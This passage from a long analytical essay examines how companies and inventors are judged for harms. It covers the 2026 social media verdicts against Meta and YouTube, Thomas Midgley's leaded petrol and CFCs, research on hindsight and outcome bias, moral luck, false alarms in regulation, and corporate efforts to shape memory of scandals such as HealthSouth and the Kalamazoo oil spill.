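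Both documents suggest that Meta wanted children below its own age limit. They contain little evidence about whether Instagram made any of those children ill, and the companies focused their defence on that question. They argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Meta pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse in Kaley's home, and said her therapist had never listed social media as a factor. YouTube said that it was more like television than social media, and that Kaley had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. But Shorts began only in 2020, so that figure doesn't cover her use of YouTube as a small child.

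The legal test was easier to meet than the companies implied. Kaley's lawyers had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and a troubled home could also be one. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her, one more than the law required. They also found that the companies knew or should have known of the danger to minors, failed to warn of it, and acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

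Thousands of similar claims are pending, so lawyers on both sides have studied how far the result might apply to them. Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes an analyst, Matthew Schettenhelm, who thinks Kaley's case was probably exceptionally strong because her side would have tried its best case first. However, Huamani and Ortutay describe the test cases as randomly selected, which weakens his argument. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said that the companies had strong grounds for appeal and that higher courts might reduce or overturn the verdicts.

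The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube plans to, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta says publicly that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". In the autumn the companies avoided a second Los Angeles test trial. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap, which runs Snapchat, settled days later.

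### New Mexico and the other states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection law. The state's investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual approaches they received and Meta's response. The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation.

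In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid held that Meta was also a public nuisance and added $567 million. He compared its platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution, as Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The comparison is apt because Meta's income comes from advertisers. Teenagers use Instagram but do not pay for it, so Meta can harm them without losing its paying customers, much as people kept buying Teflon even though its manufacture poisoned those who lived nearby.

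Biedscheid limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and ordered warnings on the platforms. He also ordered Meta to hide the number of "likes" on children's accounts unless a parent chose otherwise. He did not restrict endless feeds, automatic play or recommendation algorithms, the main features at issue in Los Angeles, reasoning that competitors use them too and that restricting only Meta would damage it. His order covers only New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

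The largest settlement came later that month. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, after the newspaper reports on its internal research, and four of them went to trial first, in Oakland. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety. Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told* quotes a whistleblower as saying, "you just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids." Ortutay reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states before Zuckerberg, its chief executive, could testify. Meta also promised daily time limits for children, no notifications during school hours and stronger age checks.

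That sum is about 8.5 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. It is far more than DuPont and its successors have paid over PFOA and related chemicals, but it is a much smaller burden for Meta because of the company's size. Settling also spared Zuckerberg from testifying and kept lawyers from showing a jury more of Meta's files.

New Mexico brought a separate suit over Cambridge Analytica. In September a jury found that Facebook had committed more than 43 million violations by deceiving users about the protection of their data (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Jurors reached that total by treating all of the state's approximately 2.1 million people as deceived on each of roughly twenty counts.

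Meta could have owed more than $215 billion at the maximum of $5,000 per violation. In October Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, about $580 per violation. Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion and objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican heard the statements or suffered from them. This objection seems serious, because the count includes people who never used Facebook. ABC News reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) that Meta's shares were trading 2 percent higher after the announcement. The company was due to report earnings that afternoon, so the rise does not prove that investors ignored the penalty, but they clearly did not panic.

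### What scientists can and cannot show

Scientists settled the medical question about tobacco three decades before the companies paid. With social media, juries have already assigned blame while researchers still disagree about how much harm there is.

*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Those who used screens more reported slightly lower well-being, but differences in use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation (a correlation of about 0.06). The study covered digital technology in general, and surveys of this kind cannot establish whether screen use caused the lower well-being or resulted from it. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population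 level.

Other evidence does point to a causal effect. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges as Facebook opened to them one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after the site arrived, relative to that of students at colleges still waiting for it. Since students did not choose when their college got access, the result is harder to explain by unhappy people seeking out Facebook. But the students were older than the children in the 2026 cases, and the early site had few of the features that Kaley's lawyers attacked.

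A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose social media lowered the well-being of one teenager in twenty by a full standard deviation, a severe drop, and did not affect the rest. The average would fall by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, which would be too small for many studies to detect reliably. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that there is ample evidence that more vulnerable children are more susceptible to the companies' designs. She added that the evidence for any single feature will be weaker because the combination matters most. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that experts have no agreed definition of social media addiction, which makes it harder to count the children it affects.

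The Los Angeles jury could be right about Kaley even if the average effect is close to zero, but its verdict cannot establish that Instagram harms teenagers in general. Jurors heard about one person and had to separate the effects of her use of two platforms from those of abuse and family trouble. No population study can do that for an individual.

### Why these judgements came sooner

The table measures the time lag from the main decision or conduct to the first major finding, payment or apology.

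| Case | Conduct | First major judgement | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers' denials | 1953 | 1998 | 45 years |
| DuPont's decision to keep releasing PFOA | 1984 | 2005 | 21 years |
| TEPCO's delay over tsunami defences | 2008 | 2011 | 3 years |
| Microsoft's campaign against Netscape | 1995 | 1999 | 4 years |
| Yahoo's help in jailing Shi Tao | 2004 | 2007 | 3 years |
| Facebook's sharing of user data | 2014 | 2019 | 5 years |
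| Instagram's and YouTube's effects on children such as Kaley | mid-2010s | 2026 | about 10 years |

TEPCO was also judged quickly, though it is not an internet firm. A reactor meltdown is visible to everyone on the day it happens, whereas a cancer or a depression may take years to appear and can have several causes. Shi Tao's imprisonment was also a distinct event, with one identifiable victim, which helps explain why Yahoo had to answer for it so soon.

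For less visible harms, the release of internal documents seems to matter most. The main tobacco leak came in 1994, and the big settlement followed four years later. Meta's leak came in 2021, and its $17 billion settlement followed five years later. The courts moved at about the same speed in both industries once the documents were out, but the companies had kept their secrets for different lengths of time before that.

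Email and shared internal networks make secrets harder to keep. Microsoft's managers argued about Netscape in writing, leaving lawyers a dated record of who knew what. At Meta, one employee could read research from many teams and copy it without a colleague's help. Tobacco executives could restrict a sensitive report to a few people, and the leaker of the Brown & Williamson papers had to work with physical copies. But searchable records do not always become public quickly, and DuPont's emails about PFOA emerged only through an unlikely lawsuit.

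Whistleblowers can provide internal documents that lawyers may otherwise wait years to see, because courts usually order a company to hand over documents only after a suit survives the first attempts to dismiss it. Section 230 made it much harder for suits against internet companies to get that far, and judges dismissed many claims about harmful posts before the plaintiffs could see any internal files. The immunity therefore protected Meta from disclosure as well as damages. Haugen's leak bypassed that barrier to disclosure, and her documents then helped plaintiffs argue that the harm lay in the company's designs. Microsoft and Yahoo had no comparable protection because neither case depended on what users had posted, and both firms faced judgement sooner than Meta did over its effects on teenagers.

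A company's story is easier to tell when its founder is still in charge. Unlike the DuPont executives who had to answer for PFOA, Zuckerberg cannot blame a predecessor, because he has run his company since he started it in 2004. He controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can keep his job when other chief executives might lose theirs. In the 2026 cases, the company owes the money, and he has kept his job despite a jury's low opinion of him.

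The short lags may also partly reflect how young these firms are. Facebook is 22 years old, so nobody could yet have discovered a harm it had hidden for 45 years. A similar table for cigarettes, drawn up 22 years after the Frank Statement, would have left out the tobacco companies' deception. Some decisions that internet firms made in the 2000s may take as long to come out.

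## How much of the later blame and credit is deserved?

Later blame is mostly fair when people at the time had warned of the harm, and mostly unfair when nobody could have known of it. For example, the American engineer Thomas Midgley led the development of both leaded petrol, which he knew was poisonous, and CFC refrigerants, whose danger to the ozone layer no one described until thirty years after his death.

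Chemists greatly admired Midgley, who worked for the carmaker General Motors (GM). The American Chemical Society gave him its highest award, the Priestley Medal, in 1941, and he was its president when he died in 1944. His reputation has since collapsed. The historian J. R. McNeill wrote in 2000 that Midgley had affected the atmosphere more than any other single organism in the planet's history, and writers now often name him among history's most harmful inventors.

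### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Midgley's team found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a fault in the way fuel burns that wastes power and can damage the engine. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it, and Midgley became one of its executives. Lead was a well-known poison, and several scientists wrote to warn the developers. Midgley had to stop work in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. He had also tested alcohol, which prevents knocking, but drivers would have needed far more of it and GM could not have controlled the supply.

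In October 1924 workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey fell ill with a severe brain disorder. Four-fifths of them had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Others had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. Within days Midgley, who had himself been poisoned less than two years earlier, washed his hands in the liquid and breathed its vapour in front of reporters, and told them he could do this every day without harm.

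The Surgeon General called a public conference on leaded petrol for 20 May 1925. A month before the conference, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech, in which he also asked whether scientific experts or commercial interests would guide the government. At the conference, Henderson and Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, opposed leaded petrol. Its makers replied that the deaths were a factory problem that better handling could solve, and that they knew of no adequate substitute.

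Ethyl had suspended sales before the conference. A committee of experts then examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer experience might show otherwise and asked for further research. Sales resumed, and for decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist paid by the industry. Kehoe argued that critics should prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

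Leaded petrol shortened the lives of millions of people and lowered children's intelligence. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* ranks it as by far the most serious of three great episodes of lead exposure, ahead of those of ancient Rome and early modern Europe. Yet when the EPA first proposed to limit leaded petrol on health grounds, in February 1972, the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would publicly support the rule, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

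Midgley is therefore to blame for exposing the public to a known poison without adequate tests, and for giving reporters an assurance that his own illness contradicted. He is harder to blame for the full scale of the harm that followed. Henderson foresaw slow, widespread poisoning, but neither he nor anyone else in 1925 had evidence that amounts of lead too small to cause obvious illness could damage a child's mind. Midgley also could not have kept leaded petrol on sale for half a century by himself.

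Popular accounts concentrate on Thomas Midgley, although Charles Kettering, who ran GM's research and was Ethyl's first president, had more power over the decision to sell leaded gasoline. Memorial Sloan Kettering, one of America's best-known cancer hospitals, is named after Kettering and Alfred Sloan, who ran GM. Midgley's life makes a better story because it contains two disasters and ends with his death in a harness of ropes and pulleys that he had built to lift himself out of bed after polio.

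### CFCs

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak could kill a family in their sleep. In 1928 GM's Frigidaire division wanted something safer. Midgley and his colleagues chose a CFC, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, which they sold as Freon. In 1930 he inhaled the gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Unlike his performance with lead, this demonstration fairly represented what he knew.

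CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

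Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger CFCs pose to the ozone layer in 1974. Midgley could hardly have worked it out in 1930, the year Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how ozone forms in the upper atmosphere. Even in the early 1970s, James Lovelock, who first measured CFCs in the open air, saw no hazard in them. A very cautious inventor might have asked where such a stable gas would end up, but would have had no means of finding out.

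Leaded gasoline and CFCs therefore don't deserve the same blame, although both came from Midgley and did harm around the world. He took a known risk with lead, whereas CFCs removed a known risk and created one that nobody could see at the time. People who resisted limits on CFCs after 1974, as DuPont did for years before phasing them out, had information that Midgley lacked.

### Judging when the outcome is known

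Anyone who judges Midgley today knows how both stories ended, and that knowledge distorts judgment even when people try to set it aside. The classic evidence is a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Israeli students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38 percent chance, compared with 21 percent among those who did not know the result.

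Fischhoff repeated this with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, telling people that something had happened made it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts they considered important. For example, the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed most relevant to those who thought the British had won.

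In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The gap shrank only to 9.2 points. In a third, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the gap was still 8.7 points. The third task is close to what a historian does when deciding what people could have foreseen in 1925.

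Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in the main analysis, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other is from 2024. Both failures combined Fischhoff's design with a study of depression and report their results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent. Chen and colleagues also replicated the finding of a related hindsight experiment with 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

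Hindsight bias is probably real, since researchers have found it in many other settings, but its size in Fischhoff's original task is uncertain. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work better.

Documents written before the outcome are the best evidence of what people knew at the time. Judge Kessler could tell what tobacco executives knew because she had their papers. Henderson's speech has a date too, so nobody can dismiss his warning as hindsight. But we remember his warning because he was right, and we easily forget that officials also heard from qualified people who disagreed. The Japanese courts had plenty of documents about Fukushima and still differed over whether the tsunami was foreseeable, because experts had disagreed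 before it came.

A second distortion is *outcome bias*, in which people judge a decision partly by its result even when they know exactly what the odds were. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical cases that differed in who made the decision and how it turned out. In one, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and extend his life by five years, but 8 percent of patients died from the surgery. The students rated the decision to operate more highly when he survived.

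*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On a scale from −3 to 3, the decision scored 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient made the decision and 1.10 when the doctor did. The corresponding effects in the original study were 0.21 and 0.53, but the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. Even the few dozen participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

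The replication tested only one scenario and had people judge whether a decision was correct rather than whether it was moral. The evidence on moral judgments is less consistent. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems, but the review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment in which bad outcomes strongly increased blame, largely because they made the person look negligent.

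If we don't know how careful an inventor was, a disaster is some evidence of carelessness. It would be a mistake to infer carelessness from the damage CFCs did, because we already know what Midgley could have checked.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

Companies seldom set out to hurt anyone, and most of the harm in these industries was a side effect of making money. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested how people judge such effects by questioning 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants profit, and the programme goes ahead and causes the harm. The other half read a version in which the programme would help the environment.

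In the harmful version, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the helpful version, only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally, although his knowledge and indifference were the same. In a second experiment, 42 people read a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his soldiers live. In the harmful version, 77 percent said he had acted intentionally, compared with 30 percent in the helpful version. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 points of blame for the harm and 1.4 out of 6 points of praise for the help.

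This result has replicated very well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which retested well-known findings in many laboratories, found an effect of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 originally, according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. A second large project also confirmed the result, but it may not hold everywhere. An Iranian replication with 416 students found the pattern in none of its 16 scenarios, though only 26 students read each one.

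Philosophers still disagree about what the finding means. Some think people call the harm "intentional" only because they want to condemn the chairman and the question gives them no other way to do it. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood offered participants a sentence saying that he had not harmed the environment intentionally but had done so knowingly and deserved blame. Many agreed with it, which seemed to support that explanation. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler then asked 67 people to rank that sentence against three alternatives. Only 21 percent put it first, while 52 percent preferred the version that called the harm intentional and also blamed him. People do seem to mean it when they call the harm intentional.

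Blaming people for harmful side effects while giving them little praise for helpful ones is easier to defend than hindsight bias. We owe it to other people not to harm them knowingly for profit, and someone who helps them by accident has shown them no goodwill. On this view, DuPont's managers deserved blame for pollution they foresaw, even though they didn't want it. The utilities that ordered reactors in the 1970s deserve little praise for preventing deaths from coal smoke, since they were mainly trying to sell electricity. These are judgments about people, though, and the public should still give full weight to lives saved by accident when it decides whether to keep a technology.

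Midgley seems to have persuaded himself that leaded petrol would be safe for the public, so he was less callous than the chairman in Knobe's experiment. The experiment does not apply to CFCs, because Midgley, unlike the chairman, did not know about the side effect.

### Luck and historical distance

Even if outcomes distort our judgment, it is difficult to ignore them, as the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams explained in a pair of 1976 papers on what Williams called *moral luck*. Nagel starts from the widely accepted principle that we should blame people only for what they control. He then describes two drivers who have both neglected to have their brakes checked. One kills a child who runs into the road, while the other meets no child. We blame the first far more, though only luck separates them. Luck also affects which temptations people face and what temperament they are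 born with, so if we removed all its effects, there would be almost nothing left to judge. Nagel thought the problem had no satisfactory solution.

In the case of lead, Midgley resembles the driver with bad brakes. If lead from exhaust pipes had turned out to be harmless, he would have taken the same gamble, but few people would now know his name. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggests a distinction that fits this case. The unlucky driver is to blame for *more* than the lucky one, because he is responsible for a death, but he is not *more to blame*. Writers who rank inventors by the number of people they killed are measuring how much harm each is to blame for, and often present it as a measure of how blameworthy each one is.

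Midgley's responsibility for the harm from CFCs is closer to that of a lorry driver in Williams's paper who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought that such a driver would feel, and ought to feel, a regret different from any bystander's, which he called agent-regret. Other people should try to comfort the driver, but they would think less of him if he felt nothing. Midgley died before scientists discovered the harm from CFCs, so he never had to consider whether he should feel such regret.

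Williams's main example is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Only success could justify the choice, and he cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. Even if he does, Williams says, those he has wronged may still have a justified complaint. Midgley's inventions did work as intended, since leaded petrol made more powerful engines possible, but that success does not justify the deaths at Bayway to the families of the men who died there.

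Distance in time raises a separate problem. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued for what he called the *relativism of distance*, the view that moral criticism loses its point when a society is so remote that its way of life is no longer a real option for us. We can understand a Bronze Age chief without asking whether he should have been a liberal. This argument doesn't shield Midgley from criticism, because America in 1925 had corporations, newspapers, public health officials and a quarrel over whether profit should outweigh expert advice. Henderson condemned the project in terms that readers today would understand.

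Miranda Fricker proposed a narrower excuse in a 2010 paper on Williams. She argues that we should not blame someone who could not have reached the relevant moral insight at their point in history. She distinguishes routine moral thinking, which applies the ideas a society already has, from exceptional thinking, which goes beyond them. In her view, we can blame people for failing at routine thinking, but if they failed only at exceptional thinking, we can at most be disappointed in them, since a few of their contemporaries did better.

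Fricker's test counts against Midgley on lead, because nobody in 1924 needed a new moral idea to see that hiding a poison's dangers from the public was wrong. He has a better excuse for not placing the burden of proving safety on the manufacturer, since few officials of the time did so either. Fricker's theory mainly concerns moral ignorance, but Midgley's ignorance about CFCs was factual. That excuses him more completely, because even someone with perfect moral judgment would have made the same decision.

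### Why prevention earns little credit

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending in each county with US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief, but not where it had spent money on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

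People who receive disaster relief know what they were given. A family whose house stays dry because of flood preparation may not know it was in danger, like the people whom nuclear power spared from coal smoke. The federal government also spent much less on preparedness than on relief, so voters may hardly have noticed the preparedness spending. In either case, a politician who wants to be re-elected has a reason to wait until after a disaster to spend money.

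People give credit for good results they can see. In the heart operation study, Aiyer and colleagues found that participants held the decision-maker more responsible after a success than after a failure. Successful prevention usually leaves no visible result. The ozone layer is an exception, because British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica in 1985 and satellites could then track it. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

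Officials may also act on a warning about a danger that never arrives. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza that resembled the strain of 1918, and one died. President Gerald Ford's advisers unanimously supported vaccinating the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said later. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme that December, after reports of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came, and the press accused the government of incompetence.

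Outcome bias explains part of that reaction. If the virus had returned and killed as it did in 1918, the same decision would have looked heroic. But the process had faults regardless of the outcome. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee never properly debated the idea.

### How often early warnings are wrong

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four, including the swine flu programme, were in fact false alarms. The review is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and builds on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The agency's first volume, published in 2001,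 studied only warnings that governments ignored. Its editors invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

The researchers looked for cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more), that the suspected risk did not exist. The table counts the cases in the chapter's full list.

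| Classification | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | ozone loss, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | nuclear power, Three Mile Island |
| Regulation traded one risk for another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
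| Genuine false alarm | 4 | swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Critics of precaution had listed CFC damage to the ozone layer as an unfounded scare, even though the damage is real. The warnings that did prove mistaken were mostly understandable. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and only later did research show that the mechanism appears not to apply to humans.

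Four false alarms in 88 cases is less than 5 percent, but that figure depends heavily on the definitions. Unsettled cases don't show whether a warning was right, and without them there are four false alarms and 28 real risks, which makes the share of false alarms 12.5 percent. Counting only alarms that led a regulator to act makes sense for judging regulators but not for judging warnings. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but it is excluded because health agencies rejected it. Adding the eleven alarms that didn't lead to regulation would raise the share to 35 percent if all of them were unfounded. The true share is lower because some of the eleven were real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

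The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2007 that the researchers had called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He wrote that they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. The standards of proof do seem uneven, because the researchers required high confidence that there was no danger before calling something a false alarm, but only some evidence of harm before calling a risk real.

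Nuclear power shows how much the sorting depended on judgment. Hansen and Tickner decided it was not a false alarm, partly because reactors were expensive and produced radioactive waste. They mention the argument that abandoning reactors made America more dependent on fossil fuels, but they do not count the deaths from burning coal instead. If they had, nuclear power could just as easily belong among the cases where avoiding one risk increased another.

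They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check. But the evidence doesn't fully support their broader conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Critics of regulation had every reason to pick their best examples, so it is significant that so many of these were real dangers. But a list of disputed warnings omits warnings that everyone now accepts, including Henderson's, and those forgotten because nothing happened. To know how seriously an official in 1925 should have taken Henderson, we would need to know how many equally qualified scientists were raising alarms at the time and how many of them were wrong.

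## How do companies and founders try to shape the record?

Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller made most of their major gifts after the public had learned the worst about their businesses, and their names are still on the institutions they founded. The Sackler family gave to museums before most people connected its name with the painkiller OxyContin, and many of those museums have since removed the name. Companies rely less on gifts. A company may instead retell the story of a disaster, change its name or, more rarely, pay historians to document the company's wrongdoing.

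### Three kinds of forgetting work

Mena and colleagues call the first kind of forgetting work *manipulating*. Right after an event, a firm tries to make the harm look smaller, draw attention elsewhere or move the blame. In 2013 British investigators found horse meat in products that supermarkets had sold as beef. One large grocer took out newspaper advertisements that described a breach in its supply chain and said horse meat posed no health risk. That was true, but the shops had also deceived people about what they were eating.

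Years after an event, a firm may start *silencing* the people who keep bringing it up. Nestlé, for example, hired a security company to infiltrate the campaign group Attac. A firm can also work so closely with its critics that they soften their criticism. Employees often silence themselves. Workers at an oil site in San Luis Obispo, California, kept quiet about a large spill for nearly forty years because they feared punishment and the subject had become taboo.

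*Undermining* means weakening the documents, monuments and stories that preserve a memory. A firm can destroy them, as the tobacco companies did with some of their files, or offer a competing story. Cadbury's museum and company booklet, for example, left out the slave labour that had once produced its cocoa.

The model predicts that these efforts will work better when the event looks like an industry-wide problem or when the firm quickly accepts full responsibility. An apology can therefore help people forget. Mena and colleagues leave open whether people actually forget an event they have forgiven or just stop being angry about it.

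### What HealthSouth shows

HealthSouth, their opening example, is weaker evidence than it looks. In March 2003 the SEC (2003) charged the hospital company and its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with overstating earnings by at least $1.4 billion. Mena and colleagues write that HealthSouth has since "completely rebuilt its reputation", but they cite only a newspaper article from 13 April 2003, less than four weeks after the charges. By then a reporter could have seen the new managers removing Scrushy's name, but it was too early to tell whether the company's reputation would recover.

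HealthSouth survived. It paid $100 million to settle the SEC's case, and in 2010 the agency distributed more than $106 million to 67,695 investors, according to NYU Law. The Department of Justice put the fraud at $2.7 billion in *HealthSouth Founder and Former CEO Richard Scrushy Charged* (2003). A jury acquitted Scrushy, the company's founder, of the fraud in 2005, but a judge later ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion.

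In January 2018 HealthSouth became Encompass Health, a change that the Associated Press (2017) expected to cost $25 million to $30 million. Encompass Health (2018) said it changed the name because many people did not know it had expanded into home care. The company's timeline goes from a new treadmill in 2001 to a strategic plan in 2006 without mentioning HealthSouth's fraud. Yet the Associated Press still mentioned the fraud in its short report on the new name, fourteen years after the charges.

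HealthSouth's timeline, which leaves out the fraud, is better evidence of forgetting work than the removal of Scrushy's name from a conference centre. A company that wanted to acknowledge the fraud would have listed it, but few companies would go on honouring a man accused of defrauding their shareholders. HealthSouth also had an easier task than most, because its fraud cost investors money and they recovered some of it, whereas a town poisoned by a company has reasons to go on remembering.

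### Who forgot the Kalamazoo River spill?

On 25 July 2010 a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan. About 843,000 gallons of heavy crude oil ran into a creek and nearly 40 miles down the Kalamazoo River. Control room staff in Alberta mistook the burst for a pressure problem, restarted the pipeline twice, and took more than 17 hours to realise what had happened. Federal investigators blamed these mistakes for 81 percent of the spilled oil, according to Michigan Public's *I can sum it up in one word and that is nightmare* (2020). Enbridge paid more than $177 million in penalties, and the clean-up cost over $1 billion, according to an estimate in FLOW Water Advocates' *14 years ago* (2024).

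How well people remembered the spill depended on what they had lost. Michigan Public's *Life five years after the nation's worst inland oil spill* (2015) reported that people in downtown Marshall seemed to have moved on, and many thought Enbridge had cleaned up well. Frank Zinn, whose family's farm lay a couple of hundred feet from the rupture, said that losing the land was "almost like a death". The family had sued, settled and sold most of the farm to Enbridge. The Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi, a tribe that relies on the river's ducks, turtles and medicinal plants, was drawing up an inventory of them so that it could prove the damage from any second spill. These are only a few interviews, but the pattern is what one would expect. The Zinns' settlement also shows how compensation can leave fewer people nearby who remember a spill, even if nobody intends it to, because a family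 that sells up no longer lives beside the creek.

Enbridge has promoted a more positive account of the spill. In September 2023 it announced that the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, had certified part of the creek as a wildlife habitat, and its communications chief posted the news online as a "turnaround story". The announcement called the spill "the 2010 Marshall release". Three weeks later the federation said that Enbridge's partner had used a $20 online form meant for back gardens, which skips the checks required of larger firms. Enbridge replied that it had followed the process and that the creek was thriving, according to Michigan Public's *National Wildlife Federation alleges Enbridge Energy improperly obtained a wildlife habitat designation* (2023).

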